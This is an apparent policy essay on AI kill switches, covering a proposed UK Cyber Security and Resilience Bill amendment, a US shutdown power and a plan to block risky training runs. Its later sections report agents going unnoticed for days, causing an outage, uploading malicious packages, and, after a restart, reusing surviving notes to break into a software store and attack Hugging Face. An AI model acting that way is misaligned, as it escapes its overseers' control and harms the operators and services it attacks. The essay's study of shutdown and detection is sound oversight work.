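
A government could misuse such a power, for example by threatening to shut down a company that had criticised it. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* points out that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. The required report to Congress and the right to go to court offer some protection, but a company could lose many customers before a court ruled.

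### The amendments to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a power to shut down data centres themselves. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that 11 MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported the idea. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have let ministers give themselves "last-resort powers" through regulations. A minister could then order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system running in one, on reasonable grounds for believing that:

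1. someone or something had compromised an important network or information system;
2. an AI system in a data centre had caused this or contributed to it;
3. the result was a catastrophic risk to essential services, national security or human life.

Operators would have had to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. These preparations are a strength of the proposal, because an operator that has never practised a shutdown may need hours to work out how to do one safely. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and the High Court could have cancelled an order or awarded compensation.

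However, the amendment covered AI systems available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it might not have applied to a fleet that a company ran only for its own research.

The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026. In September, Lord Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected it. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* quotes the government's reply that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off". The government also argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

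This is a good objection to relying on a British switch for a fleet in Texas, but a weaker one to having a switch for a dangerous fleet in Britain. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, but the amendment does not replace the power to stop an incident while it is happening.

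Dependence on foreign providers also gives other governments the power to cut off services. In a survey by the technology company Proton, cited by ITPro, 74 per cent of respondents worried about losing access to cloud services. If the US government ordered a developer to shut down a model, British hospitals that used it could lose access too.

### Blocking training before it starts

Amodei's plan of 30 November 2026 would let the American government block training runs it considers too risky. It would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

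Blocking a training run avoids much of the damage that a shutdown causes, because no customer yet depends on the new model. But officials would have to judge how dangerous a model would be before it exists. They could test its predecessor and ask evaluators working inside the company, though neither can reliably predict what the next model will do. Blocking training also would not help with agents that are already running, which can delete a database without any new training.

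### Noticing the trouble

A shutdown switch is of no use until a person or program detects a reason to use it. Agents can do harm for as long as it takes to notice the problem, decide what to do and carry out the shutdown. If noticing takes three days, deciding takes an hour and the shutdown takes ten minutes, a switch that works in one minute instead of ten shortens the total by only 0.2 per cent.

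Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that in July, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages and files for several days before anyone noticed. According to WeLiveSecurity, a news site run by the security company ESET, the agents overloaded a system and caused an outage, which alerted the staff. If the agents had been more careful, the staff might not have noticed them.

Even after noticing a problem, people have to find out which agents are responsible. An executive at the data company ThoughtSpot writes in TechRadar that more than 2,000 malicious packages were uploaded to RubyGems, a public software library, in May. Researchers attributed them to a swarm of OpenAI agents. The library's operators could see the packages, but they could not tell from that alone which account to block or which company to call. The executive concludes that companies should know exactly what each agent can reach and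 be able to revoke its access separately. This would make the lower levels of shutdown faster, but people would still need a way to notice the problem.

Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn't Go Where Humans Cannot See* argues that a kill switch is impossible in the scenarios that need it most, because people cannot understand in time what the agents are doing. This claim is too strong, because a program that enforces a limit on the whole fleet can stop the agents without anyone understanding why they exceeded it. But if the limit is too low, the program will keep interrupting harmless work, and staff may switch the program off.

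A shutdown also does not remove what agents have left behind. After the outage, OpenAI cancelled credentials, deleted the agents' messages, repaired the security flaws and restarted the exercise on 8 July with new safeguards. But some notes had survived on its systems, according to WeLiveSecurity, and the new agents used them. They broke into OpenAI's software store again through another unknown flaw, then attacked Hugging Face. Sobel's amendment would have required operators to report an incident and fix its causes before restarting, but OpenAI had already tried to fix the causes before it restarted its agents.
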